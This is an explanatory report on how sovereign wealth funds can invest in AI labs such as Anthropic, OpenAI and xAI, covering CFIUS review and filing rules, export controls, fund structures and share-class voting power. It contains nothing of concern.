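OpenAI and Anthropic are harder cases. A technology counts as critical under the rules only if it falls under one of several existing controls, however important it is to national security. These controls cover weapons, nuclear technology, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and many items on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of civilian goods and technology subject to export controls. The definition also includes emerging and foundational technologies that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control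 Reform Act of 2018.

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights. Later that year, the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not formally repeal it until late 2026.

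The delay may have mattered for CFIUS because its definition of a critical technology depends on which items are on the list, not on whether the Commerce Department enforces the controls. When QIA bought Anthropic shares in September 2025, a cautious lawyer would have had to consider whether the lab's model weights were still a critical technology. If the repeal removed the whole rule, model weights no longer make a lab a TID business on this ground.

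On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement altogether, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

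One legal basis for the first letter was section 1758, which also appears in the CFIUS definition. Together, the letter and the definition suggest that the models were critical technologies for 18 days, which would have made Anthropic a TID business, though this is an inference and not an official ruling. The letter's other basis, a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence, would not have had the same effect because it restricts particular exports and adds nothing to the Commerce Control List.

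The inference also depends on the letter being legally sound. Mayer Brown describes the letter as the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three Commerce advisory opinions had said that remote use of cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

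No known purchase by a sovereign investor depended on the answer. An agreement signed before a section 1758 control begins is not a covered investment on the basis of that control. Anthropic announced its Series H in May 2026 and listed in November, so neither fell within the 18 days. But the episode shows that a lab's status can change suddenly. To impose a lasting control, the department could add models above a certain capability to the Commerce Control List, an option Mayer Brown mentions.

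Labs may also develop critical technologies other than models. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was designing its own AI chips with Broadcom, and export controls cover the technology for making advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restored licence requirements for exports of advanced chips and related technology to countries including the Gulf states, and extended them to five more, including Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If these controls cover a lab's chip designs, the lab is a TID business even if its models are not critical technologies.

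Personal data is the most likely way for OpenAI and Anthropic to qualify. The rules cover genetic test results and ten other kinds of data, including health information, certain financial data, precise location and biometric templates. For those ten kinds, a company usually qualifies if it has held identifiable data on more than a million people in the past year. Chatbot users often describe illnesses or ask about their mental health, and a lab that stores those conversations under account names probably passes that number easily.

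The list has no category for chat logs. Its category for private messages covers only services with a primary purpose of letting users communicate with one another, and a chatbot user is communicating with a model. Private messages on the social network X, which xAI acquired in 2025, fit that category much better.

The million-person threshold does not apply to a company that tailors its products to US national security agencies or markets to them. Making a product for the military meets this test, but offering a general discount to public employees does not. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the Department of War used Claude widely before it fell out with Anthropic in 2026. If Anthropic adapted its service for the department, even a small collection of sensitive data could make it a TID business.

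The reason a lab counts as a TID business affects what CFIUS can review. If a lab qualifies only because it holds users' health data, CFIUS might be able to review a foreign fund's stake that comes with a board observer seat, even if the observer hears little of technical value, because the board trigger applies to every TID business. CFIUS might not be able to review a stake that comes only with briefings on how the lab trains its models, because the trigger for material nonpublic technical information covers only information about critical technologies or certain infrastructure.

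This gap makes the rules weaker at protecting AI secrets. MLex (2026) reports that CFIUS investigators are sceptical of access to sensitive personal data in any deal, not just those involving AI. But a sovereign investor that wanted to build its own models would probably find a lab's training methods more useful than personal data such as users' medical questions.

### When the parties must file

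Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, filing is compulsory in two situations.

One mandatory filing rule covers state-owned buyers. The parties must file if a foreign investor acquires 25% or more of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state has 49% or more of the votes in that investor. State funds such as PIF and QIA clearly meet the 49% threshold. Whether MGX meets it depends on who owns MGX. The rules treat an owner of at least half the votes in a company as if it owned all of them. If Abu Dhabi owned all of Mubadala and Mubadala had 51% of the votes in MGX, Abu Dhabi would count as holding 100% of MGX. If Mubadala had 48% and MGX had no other state shareholder, Abu Dhabi would be just below the threshold.

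Every known sovereign stake falls below the 25% threshold, so this rule covers none of them. A quarter of Anthropic would have cost about $375 billion at its listing price. Because of the founders' special share, it would also have carried much less than a quarter of the votes.

In the other situation, the parties must file whatever the size of the stake if a foreign investor makes a covered investment in a company whose critical technology would need a US licence for export to that investor. A 0.5% stake with an observer seat can be enough. The licence requirement may also arise from the nationality of someone who owns 25% or more of the investor. Most export licence exceptions don't remove the duty to file, but a few do, including one for many encryption products.

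For stakes below a quarter of the votes, the duty to file with CFIUS therefore depends on whether the lab has critical technology. If a lab is a TID business only because of personal data, a sovereign investor can buy such a stake and place an observer on the board without filing. But if the lab's chip designs need a licence for export to Singapore or the UAE, an investor from that country must file before placing an observer on the board.

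When a filing is mandatory, the parties must submit it at least 30 days before the deal closes. They can file either a short declaration or a full notice. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advise companies to consider the full notice when a deal involves complex ownership, technology or data, as a state fund's investment in a lab usually would.

### Convertible notes and loans

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, so a state fund could finance a lab for years without owning any shares. The note carries no shareholder vote until it converts. Buying one is not reviewable if it brings neither control nor any of the three triggers.

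Before a note converts into shares, CFIUS may still count the rights the investor would gain. It considers how soon conversion is likely, whether the investor can cause it, and whether the size and rights of the future stake are already clear. If the note converts only after an event outside the investor's control, and into an unknown number of shares, CFIUS will disregard those shares for now. If the investor can choose to convert the note into half the company after six months, CFIUS may count those shares from the start.

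Before the listing, Mowshowitz described Anthropic's convertible notes as in effect already converted, so if a sovereign investor held any, CFIUS would have had good reason to consider the shares they would become. But if those shares carried only voting rights and a financial return, CFIUS would still have had nothing to review.

A plain loan is outside the rules unless a default or similar event makes it likely that the lender will gain control of the business, or gain shares that come with one of the triggers. A loan that gives the lender shareholder-like rights can be covered from the start. The regulation treats a foreign bank's loan to a TID business as a covered investment if the bank receives dividends and one of the business's fifteen board seats. CFIUS is less likely to have jurisdiction over ordinary commercial contracts. In the regulation's examples, a foreign company can buy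 an American manufacturer's entire annual output, or license its technology, without the deal counting as a control transaction, though export controls may still apply to the technology.

### Investors from exempt countries

Investors from a few allied countries are exempt from the covered-investment rules, though not from the control rules. The list of countries, which is published separately from the regulation, began with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom in 2020, and New Zealand was added in 2022. The Gulf states and Singapore are not on it, so the Gulf funds, GIC and Temasek don't qualify.

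A Gulf fund could not solve this by setting up a company in London. At least 75% of an exempt company's directors and board observers must be nationals of the United States or an exempt country. Any individual who owns 10% or more of the company must also be a national of one of those countries, and any corporate owner of that size must be based in one. If the company is not listed on a stock exchange, investors from those countries must own at least 80% of it, which would disqualify a private London subsidiary of QIA whoever sits on its board.

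### How a 3% stake can come under review

Suppose a foreign state fund pays $3 billion for 3% of Alder, the hypothetical lab worth $100 billion. A state outside the exempt group owns all of the fund. At first the fund has only voting rights. It later gains an observer seat, then technical briefings, and finally buys another 5%. The outcome depends on why Alder is a TID business.

| Step | Alder has critical technology that needs a licence for export to the fund's country | Alder is a TID business through personal data alone |
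|---|---|---|
| Buys 3% with votes only | No review, no filing | No review, no filing |
| Gains a board observer | CFIUS may review; filing required | CFIUS may review; filing voluntary |
| Gains briefings on how the technology works | CFIUS may review; filing required | No review of the briefings alone, no filing |
| Buys 5% more without new rights | No new review if CFIUS has cleared the existing rights, no filing | Same, if the parties filed earlier and CFIUS cleared the observer |
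| Buys 5% more with a board seat | CFIUS may review; filing required | CFIUS may review; filing voluntary |

The first purchase brings none of the triggers. Its 3% of the votes would not give the fund control, even if the fund secretly hoped to learn about AI and so failed the conditions of the 10% exception.

CFIUS can review the observer seat even though the fund buys no new shares, because it can review any change in an existing investor's rights that could create control or a covered investment. If filing is mandatory, the parties must file at least 30 days before the seat takes effect. CFIUS could also treat the arrangement as evasion if the fund and Alder planned the seat from the beginning and split the deal to avoid review.

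CFIUS's approval of the observer would not cover the briefings, because they give the fund a new kind of access. Alder might also need an export licence to share the technology with the fund's staff. If Alder is a TID business only because of the personal data it handles, the briefings do not create a new ground for CFIUS review unless the fund also begins to advise on how Alder uses that data.

The last purchase raises the fund's stake to 8%. The 10% exception no longer applies, because an investor with an observer seat is not solely passive, but an 8% stake with an observer seat would not normally amount to control. If CFIUS has already cleared the observer seat and any reviewable briefings, buying more shares on the same terms is not a new covered investment. If the parties chose not to file for the observer seat, CFIUS can still review that change in rights later. A board seat would be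 a new right in either case.

If the fund's votes reached 25%, filing would be mandatory even if Alder had no critical technology. A fund that had already gained direct control of Alder with CFIUS's approval could buy more shares or add rights without a new review.

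## Investing through funds and offshore vehicles

A state can own part of a lab without appearing among its shareholders. It can invest through an American fund that buys the lab's shares, a manager such as MGX that pools many investors' money, or a vehicle that exists only to hold one company's stock. The lab then deals with the fund, and the state's rights depend on its contract with the fund's manager.

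### Votes and information along the chain

Most private funds are partnerships. The general partner runs the fund, picks its investments and votes its shares. The limited partners supply most of the money and take most of the profit, but they don't manage the fund.

Suppose a state fund puts $400 million into a $2 billion American fund, which spends the full $2 billion on a 2% stake in Alder, the hypothetical lab worth $100 billion. Alder's share register lists only the American fund. The state fund has a claim on 0.4% of Alder's value, but the American fund's general partner votes the whole 2%. Alder sends its shareholder reports to the general partner, which gives the state fund what the partnership agreement requires, typically the American fund's accounts and the current value of the holding. The government behind the state fund learns only what the state fund passes on.

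The state fund might also invest through a Cayman Islands company, which becomes a limited partner in the American fund. The general partner would still have the vote, but its investor list would show a Cayman company instead of a state.

### The CFIUS rule for fund investors

Large limited partners often get a seat on a fund's advisory committee. Under the covered-investment rules, giving advice on certain company decisions can bring a small stake under review, so a committee seat might look like a trigger. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* gives the text of section 800.307, under which an indirect investment with such a seat is not a covered investment if it meets six conditions:

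1. A general partner or its equivalent has exclusive management of the fund.
2. That manager is not a foreign person.
3. The committee cannot approve, block or otherwise control the fund's investments, or the manager's decisions about companies the fund owns. It could not veto the purchase of more Alder shares or direct how the manager votes them.
4. The foreign investor has no such power outside the committee either. It also cannot, on its own, dismiss the manager, prevent the manager's dismissal, choose the manager or set the manager's pay.
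5. The investor gets no material nonpublic technical information through its committee seat.
6. The investment brings none of the access, board rights or involvement in decisions that would bring a direct stake under review.

A state fund fails the fourth condition if it can dismiss the manager on its own. If dismissal requires partners with more than half the capital, a fund with 60% would fail, but one with 20% would need other partners' support.

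The committee may still provide industry expertise, as it does in the regulation's example. It may also waive a limit on how the manager allocates investments, or a conflict of interest, for instance when the manager wants to sell Alder shares from one of its funds to another. CFIUS can treat such a waiver as control only in "extraordinary circumstances", which the rule does not define.

The exception is narrow. An investor that meets the sixth condition has none of the rights that would normally make its stake reviewable, so it mainly confirms that the committee seat alone does not make the stake reviewable. A limited partner without a seat does not need the exception, and one that fails a condition is not automatically reviewable, because CFIUS still has to apply its ordinary tests.

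A vehicle that holds shares in only one company can probably use the exception too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investment fund* (2020) includes entities that would be investment companies if not for certain exemptions, and private funds commonly rely on those exemptions.

Whether a fund is foreign depends on more than its address. JD Supra's *Definition of Foreign Person and Application to Investment Entities* explains that lawyers also consider the general partner's location and the investors' nationalities, stakes and rights. A Cayman fund that Americans run from New York may therefore count as American.

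### MGX as a manager of other people's money

MGX has described the outside backers of its $49 billion first fund only as institutional and private investors, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI and SpaceX among the fund's 14 investments. It is less clear whether MGX's Anthropic shares belong to the fund or to MGX itself.

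If the fund has the usual structure, the outside investors are limited partners and an MGX company is the general partner. MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, would then hold any votes that came with the lab shares, including shares bought with outsiders' money. This reverses the usual position of a state fund that becomes a limited partner in an American fund and gives up the vote on the shares its money buys. MGX would direct all $49 billion even if Abu Dhabi had supplied only a fifth of it. Tolomia reports that MGX eventually wants to manage more than $100 billion.

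The CFIUS fund exception would be of little use here because MGX is almost certainly a foreign person, so its fund would fail the second condition. A foreign investor with a seat on an MGX advisory committee would need another way to show that its indirect stake in a lab was not a covered investment.

A lab that sells shares to MGX may also not know who the outside investors are. It could require MGX to name them before the sale, but no public document shows whether any of the three labs did.

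### Asking for the names of limited partners

Fund managers often promise to keep their investors' names secret. In May 2023 the US Treasury said in published guidance that such promises do not bind CFIUS. When the committee reviews a deal, it may ask about every foreign investor directly or indirectly involved, including limited partners. It often asks where they are based and who ultimately owns them, and may ask what rights they have in the fund or the US company. CFIUS also looks past shell companies to who is really investing.

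According to the law firm Covington (2023), CFIUS already demanded full investor lists in some cases, mostly fund deals involving China. With well-known managers from allied countries, it had often accepted a summary, or had not asked for details of limited partners whose indirect interest in the US business was below 5%. The state fund with 0.4% of Alder could have stayed unnamed under that practice. CFIUS may now ask for the fund's name, its share of the money, any government ownership and any side letter. The parties have three days to answer, or two if they filed only a short declaration.

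But the guidance doesn't require anyone to file. If an American fund buys a small stake with no special rights, CFIUS may never review the deal or ask for the names of the fund's investors.

### SpaceX and Tomales Bay Capital

The best-documented example of layered foreign ownership is in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The evidence comes from a Delaware lawsuit against Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm that bought SpaceX shares, placed them in funds and sold interests in those funds. Its owner, Iqbaljit Kahlon, charged most investors in the fund at issue 2% a year and 20% of the gains.

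While SpaceX was private, it had a right of first refusal to buy any shares a holder wanted to sell, which let it decide who became a direct shareholder. But it had no legal power over sales of interests in a fund that already owned its shares, as the trial judge explained in *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.* (Laster, 2025). It relied instead on a few trusted middlemen. SpaceX expected one of them, Kahlon, to tell it in advance about potentially controversial investors, but he did not usually disclose who his limited partners were, and the company did not require him to.

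SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy on investors from hostile countries. He did ask fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners because they could make government contracts harder to win, ProPublica reported in March 2025, but his list did not include the Gulf states.

Kahlon testified that SpaceX nonetheless found Chinese investors acceptable if they invested through entities in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. Lawyers did not ask Johnsen about this in the public part of his deposition. In *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted the finding that SpaceX had permitted such investments. ProPublica reported in October 2025 that Kahlon also testified that some Chinese investors owned SpaceX shares directly.

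Foreign investors often use Cayman companies to save tax, but American companies less commonly prefer the arrangement. ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts, and 12 had never heard of an American company requiring it and could think of no purpose except to hide Chinese ownership. The experts also offered a more innocent explanation, that SpaceX wanted to keep legal investments from drawing attention from Congress and the press. That would still involve hiding the investor's nationality.

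#### The investor list

Tomales Bay and SpaceX both asked the court to keep certain exhibits secret, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Addressing Motions for Continued Confidential Treatment* (2026) records. ProPublica opposed them and won on appeal in June 2026, in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P. v. Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited* (2026). The unsealed records included a list of investors in Tomales Bay funds that had bought SpaceX stock. ProPublica published these details:

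| Investor | Known connection | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a dozen investors | Addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia | $800,000 to $40m each | 2018–2021 |
| An entity owned by David Su | Co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi | $15m | 2020 |
| HAL9001 Partners Fund I | Delaware company; source of the money unknown | About $10m | 2020 |
| Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital | Investment firm with an office in Qatar | About $48m | 2017–2020 |
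| AM FIG Cayman Limited | Address in Doha; owner unknown | About $10m | 2020 |

Some of the funds may also have owned other companies, so the amounts invested in SpaceX could be smaller. The holdings were tiny in any case. Bracket's $48 million would have bought about 0.14% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion.

None of this proves that a foreign state owned a hidden stake. The investors in China and Russia whom ProPublica could identify appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children. Tomales Bay's lawyer said that most or all of the people on the list were not citizens of a hostile country, and that some only had mailing addresses there. Kahlon told Johnsen in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records don't show whether that money went into these deals. It may also have been the family's private wealth, which is separate from the state's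 fund, QIA.

Every dated purchase in the table was made before xAI existed, and more than four years before it merged with SpaceX. The investors were buying into a rocket company, and those who kept their interests now indirectly own a share of xAI.

Su's investment shows why an investor's identity can matter even when the stake is small. His firm had backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX, and the US government later imposed sanctions on two satellite companies in the firm's portfolio. MPCi said Su was a Singapore citizen living in Singapore and had received no non-public information about SpaceX. ProPublica found no evidence that he had done anything improper.

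#### What the investors could learn

In 2021 Kahlon sought money from Leo Group, a listed Chinese company. According to minutes of the meeting, he promised quarterly updates on SpaceX's business development, visits to the company and opportunities to interview its finance chief. Tomales Bay's lawyer said in 2026 that its investors were passive limited partners who had received only fund financials, including quarterly valuations.

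Both accounts could be true. Leo Group signed on 15 November 2021 and Kahlon returned its $50 million a week later, so Leo Group probably never received what he had promised. But the statement about the other investors comes from the firm itself and is hard to check. Kahlon had used messaging apps that deleted many of his messages, and the judge raised his burden of proof as a sanction.

Under today's CFIUS rules, a tour that revealed how SpaceX builds its rockets would probably count as technical access, and an investor with a right to such tours could not use the fund exception. Interviews about SpaceX's finances would not count as technical access.

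Leo Group lost its place in the fund after it announced the investment, as Chinese stock exchange rules required, and issued a press release. Articles about the investment drew millions of views. Johnsen saw one, worried about a CFIUS review and government contracts, and told Kahlon that the fund could not buy SpaceX shares while Leo Group remained in it. Kahlon had admitted Chinese investors before, but none that were publicly traded and required to disclose. SpaceX could force out a limited partner because the fund still needed the company's permission to buy shares, but it did so only after learning the investor's name from the press.

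### Questions from Congress and a ban on Chinese buyers

In February 2026, days after SpaceX announced the xAI merger, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Pentagon how many SpaceX shares belonged to investors with ties to China and other adversaries. Their letter also asked whether those investors had non-public information (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The senators noted that outsiders could not tell what percentage Chinese investors owned, and wrote that the merger made their questions more pressing.

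They also asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed SpaceX for "foreign ownership, control or influence", a separate test for contractors that handle classified work. The test covers a foreign interest's indirect as well as direct power over a company, so investing through a fund would not by itself avoid it.

SpaceX was stricter when it sold shares to the public in June. The lead banks told the other banks to refuse orders from mainland China and Hong Kong, and people with knowledge of the decision attributed it to guidance on US arms-export rules, according to Chan's *Chinese, HK investors banned from SpaceX IPO on security grounds*. The law did not forbid those investors from buying shares, according to a Citigroup note cited by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) reported that OpenAI is likely to impose the same restriction when it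 lists.

The ban applied to orders in the offering. It did not remove investors who already held a stake in SpaceX through a fund, and it did not apply to the Gulf states.

For a lab that wants a state's money without its influence, an American fund has an advantage over a direct sale, because the general partner votes the shares and the state has no contract with the lab through which to seek more rights. But the lab may not know whose money it has accepted. QIA was publicly named when it bought Anthropic shares directly, though its rights were not made public. A hidden limited partner probably has weak rights, but the lab cannot check whether the same government also holds another stake or owns the site of its next data centre.

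## Shares with no vote or too few votes to matter

A lab can deny an investor voting power by selling it shares with no vote, or by selling it ordinary voting shares and giving someone else enough votes to win every ballot.

Non-voting shares restrict only the investors who hold them. When founders hold a majority of the votes, no outside investor can outvote them, even one whose identity the lab doesn't know. This protection lasts only while the founders agree among themselves and keep their special rights.

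Anthropic uses both methods, and its prospectus describes them in detail. OpenAI and SpaceX rely mainly on giving the decisive votes to someone else.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and probably most private investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
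| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

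According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so an investor can't buy a say in choosing them. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

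Anthropic can't dilute Class F by issuing new stock. If it doubled the number of Class A shares, the founders' single Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote. The founders decide by majority how to cast it, so any four of the seven control the result (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the employees' Class E shares carry votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Even then, a foreign fund would not have a decisive role.

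Anthropic sold more Class N shares when it listed. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm, bought 313 million of them for about $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A shares, which carry a vote. The equal price suggests that neither side thought the Class A vote was worth much, although the seven companies also had commercial reasons to invest.

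### Which class the sovereign investors hold

No public document states whether GIC, QIA and Temasek hold Class A or Class N shares. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC is keeping its investment after the listing, so its share class still matters.

Most of the sovereign investors probably hold Class A shares. The shares MGX bought in the public offering were certainly Class A. The prospectus describes Class N holders as mainly business partners, and none of the seven buyers in November was a sovereign investor. But "mainly" allows exceptions, and Mubadala may be one.

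CNBC's anonymous sources described the Anthropic shares that FTX's estate sold in 2024 as Class B shares without votes, so Mubadala got no vote with the ones it bought. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reports that "voting preferred" shareholders elected one director before the listing, which implies that some preferred shares had no vote. If Mubadala kept its shares, they probably became Class N at the listing, because a voting class would have given Mubadala votes it never bought.

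CNBC's sources said the old Class B shares would give their new owners no votes. Today's Class N shares, by contrast, generally convert into voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus. So if Mubadala sold Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, that buyer would generally gain votes. If it transferred them to MGX, which it helped found, the result would depend on whether the two count as affiliated.

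Since the listing, non-voting shares have done little to stop a particular investor from getting votes, because any fund can buy Class A shares on Nasdaq without asking Anthropic. Class F shares protect the founders' majority against those purchases too.

### How much a small block of votes counts

All Class A shares together cast 49.9% of the general vote, so a fund with 3% of the Class A votes has about 1.5% of the general vote (0.03 × 0.499). It has no vote in the election of the Trust's four directors.

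A fund's share of Class A differs from its share of the company, because Class N shares count towards ownership but not votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the stock, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares. Amazon, Google, the other buyers in the November private sale and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about 4.75 billion of these as Class N. That leaves roughly 8.5 billion Class A shares, or somewhat fewer if other partners also hold Class N.

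GIC's stake of about 1% would be some 133 million shares. If they are all Class A, GIC has 1.6% of the Class A votes and 0.8% of the general vote. Anthropic's Class N keeps Amazon and Google from voting, which raises the voting share of everyone who holds Class A, including sovereign funds, but Class F then halves that share in the general vote.

MGX's figures are a little higher. It gained $20 billion, which at the first day's closing price means it owned at least 206 million shares. If those are all Class A, they carry at least 2.4% of the Class A votes and 1.2% of the general vote.

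The same distinction affects which shareholders the public learns about, because the 5% threshold for naming a shareholder applies to each voting class. A fund would cross it with about 425 million Class A shares, about a third fewer than 5% of all the company's outstanding shares. Those 425 million shares were worth $41 billion at the first day's close.

Investors with so few votes can't outvote Anthropic's seven founders when the founders agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, those shares make up about a fifth of the class and add another 10% of the general vote to the founders' 50.1%.

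A fund's Class A votes count for more when no majority of the founders supports a position, because the founders' company then generally has to cast the Class F vote in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A fund with 3% of Class A effectively has 3% of the total vote. Suppose Class A splits 51 to 49 in favour of a merger. Class F splits the same way and the merger passes, but if the fund changes sides, it fails by 48 to 52. Seven founders voting yes or no can't deadlock unless someone abstains, but a group that had shrunk to six or four could split evenly.

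Class F can also end. A founder can leave the group by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being at fault in certain ways, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If the group has fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days, the special share ends. A fund's portion of the general vote would then roughly double, even if it bought no more shares.

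KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the prospectus, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up each year. The Trust would still choose a majority of the board, because Class T has no expiry date.

### Who elects the board at OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI gives outside shareholders even less say over its directors than Anthropic does. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares at the time. Later funding rounds have diluted that stake, but its power over the board comes from special rights and doesn't shrink with it. MGX could double its OpenAI holding without gaining any more say over the board.

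On other ballots, the votes of large investors could count. Delaware law normally requires a majority of shareholder votes to approve a merger, and the Foundation owns far less than half of the company. It would therefore need other shareholders' support, unless its special rights also give it a majority on such questions. SoftBank's vote would matter most because it holds roughly 13%, while MGX's known purchases are much smaller.

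SpaceX has a more familiar arrangement, in which Elon Musk holds a class of shares with ten votes each and ordinary shares have one. Before the merger with xAI, regulatory filings put his holding at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, enough to elect the directors alone. A Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it among seven people.

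HUMAIN's former xAI stake became about 0.25% of SpaceX. If Musk had kept 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, all other shareholders would share 21% of the votes on 58% of the equity, and HUMAIN would have about 0.09% of the vote. The merger and the listing have changed those proportions, but no realistic correction would give HUMAIN enough votes to matter.

The three companies also differ in how easily control could pass to someone else. Musk could in principle sell or lose his majority, and his successor might be more or less careful about foreign shareholders. The Trust and the Foundation don't hold their board powers as an investment, so they have no financial reason to sell them.

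### Votes the law gives to non-voting shares

Anthropic's Class N shares have no votes "except as otherwise required by law", and the law does require some. Delaware law governs votes at Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, which are both Delaware corporations. xAI was a Nevada company, but its former investors now hold stock in SpaceX. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs those investors' votes.

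Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any change to the company's charter that would harm the special rights of that class. If Anthropic wanted to stop Class N shares from converting to Class A when sold, for example, the Class N holders would have to approve the change in a separate vote, where the founders' 50.1% would not count. A class also votes on changes to its par value and, unless the charter provides otherwise, to the number of shares the company may issue in that class.

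The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted this right narrowly in 2024. Holders of non-voting shares in Snap and Fox argued that the companies needed their approval for amendments that protected senior officers from certain lawsuits. The court disagreed because all shareholders had the right to sue, not just the non-voting class. Delaware law also doesn't normally give non-voting shares a vote on mergers. A class vote therefore protects the terms of the shares but gives holders almost no influence over the business.

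A state investor holding Class N shares would also have little say in votes of that class, because Amazon and Google own about three-quarters of the known Class N shares and could together decide any class vote.

Texas has a similar rule with a longer list of triggers, which by default includes creating a new class that ranks equal to or ahead of the existing one. Texas also requires a two-thirds vote for mergers and charter changes, though a company's charter may lower this to a simple majority. Musk would not need other shareholders' support with 79% of the votes, but he would if SpaceX kept the two-thirds rule and his share fell below that level.

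None of this is likely to worry CFIUS, whose rules do not treat a right to block changes to one's own class as control.

Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue, whether or not their shares carry votes, if directors fail to balance profit against the interests of affected people and the company's stated public purpose. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Every sovereign investor known to hold Anthropic stock probably qualifies. But suing is a poor way to influence a lab, because the statute protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

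### Vetoes before a listing and votes gained on a sale

Preferred shareholders in private companies often share a veto. Using it usually requires a majority of the preferred shares, or of one series, so a small holder needs other holders' support.

The known sovereign stakes fall well short of a majority of any series of shares. GIC invested a little over $4.5 billion in Anthropic across three rounds. Even if nearly all of that had gone into the smallest round, which raised $13 billion, GIC would have held about 35% of that series. HUMAIN's $3 billion was 15% of xAI's last round. A private contract could still give a single investor a veto.

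Anthropic's former charter shows a weaker version. According to loops, earlier versions required certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the voting preferred shareholders. On a full board of seven, five directors could therefore act without that director's approval. By September 2026 the charter had limited the special role to a matter of dilution, though loops suspects that a private agreement gave the director other powers. Any sovereign investor with voting preferred shares had a small say in choosing this director until the listing.

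Anthropic needed investors' consent for the founders' special share. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. Outside investors' votes carried unusual weight on this question, because the result would decide whether their later votes could affect outcomes. How GIC, QIA and MGX voted, if they had votes, is not public. OpenAI has not yet listed, so any veto its investors have may still be in force, and a listing could give them similar bargaining power.

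Once a company has listed, a fund can also gain votes by buying non-voting shares from another investor. Suppose a sovereign fund bought Amazon's entire stake in Anthropic, which was worth $161 billion at the offer price. The 1.94 billion non-voting shares would become voting Class A shares, making up about 19% of the enlarged class and carrying 9.3% of the general vote. The purchase would cost more than three times the size of MGX's first fund and would not win one board seat against the founders. If Class F later ended, however, the fund's share of the general vote would rise to 19%.

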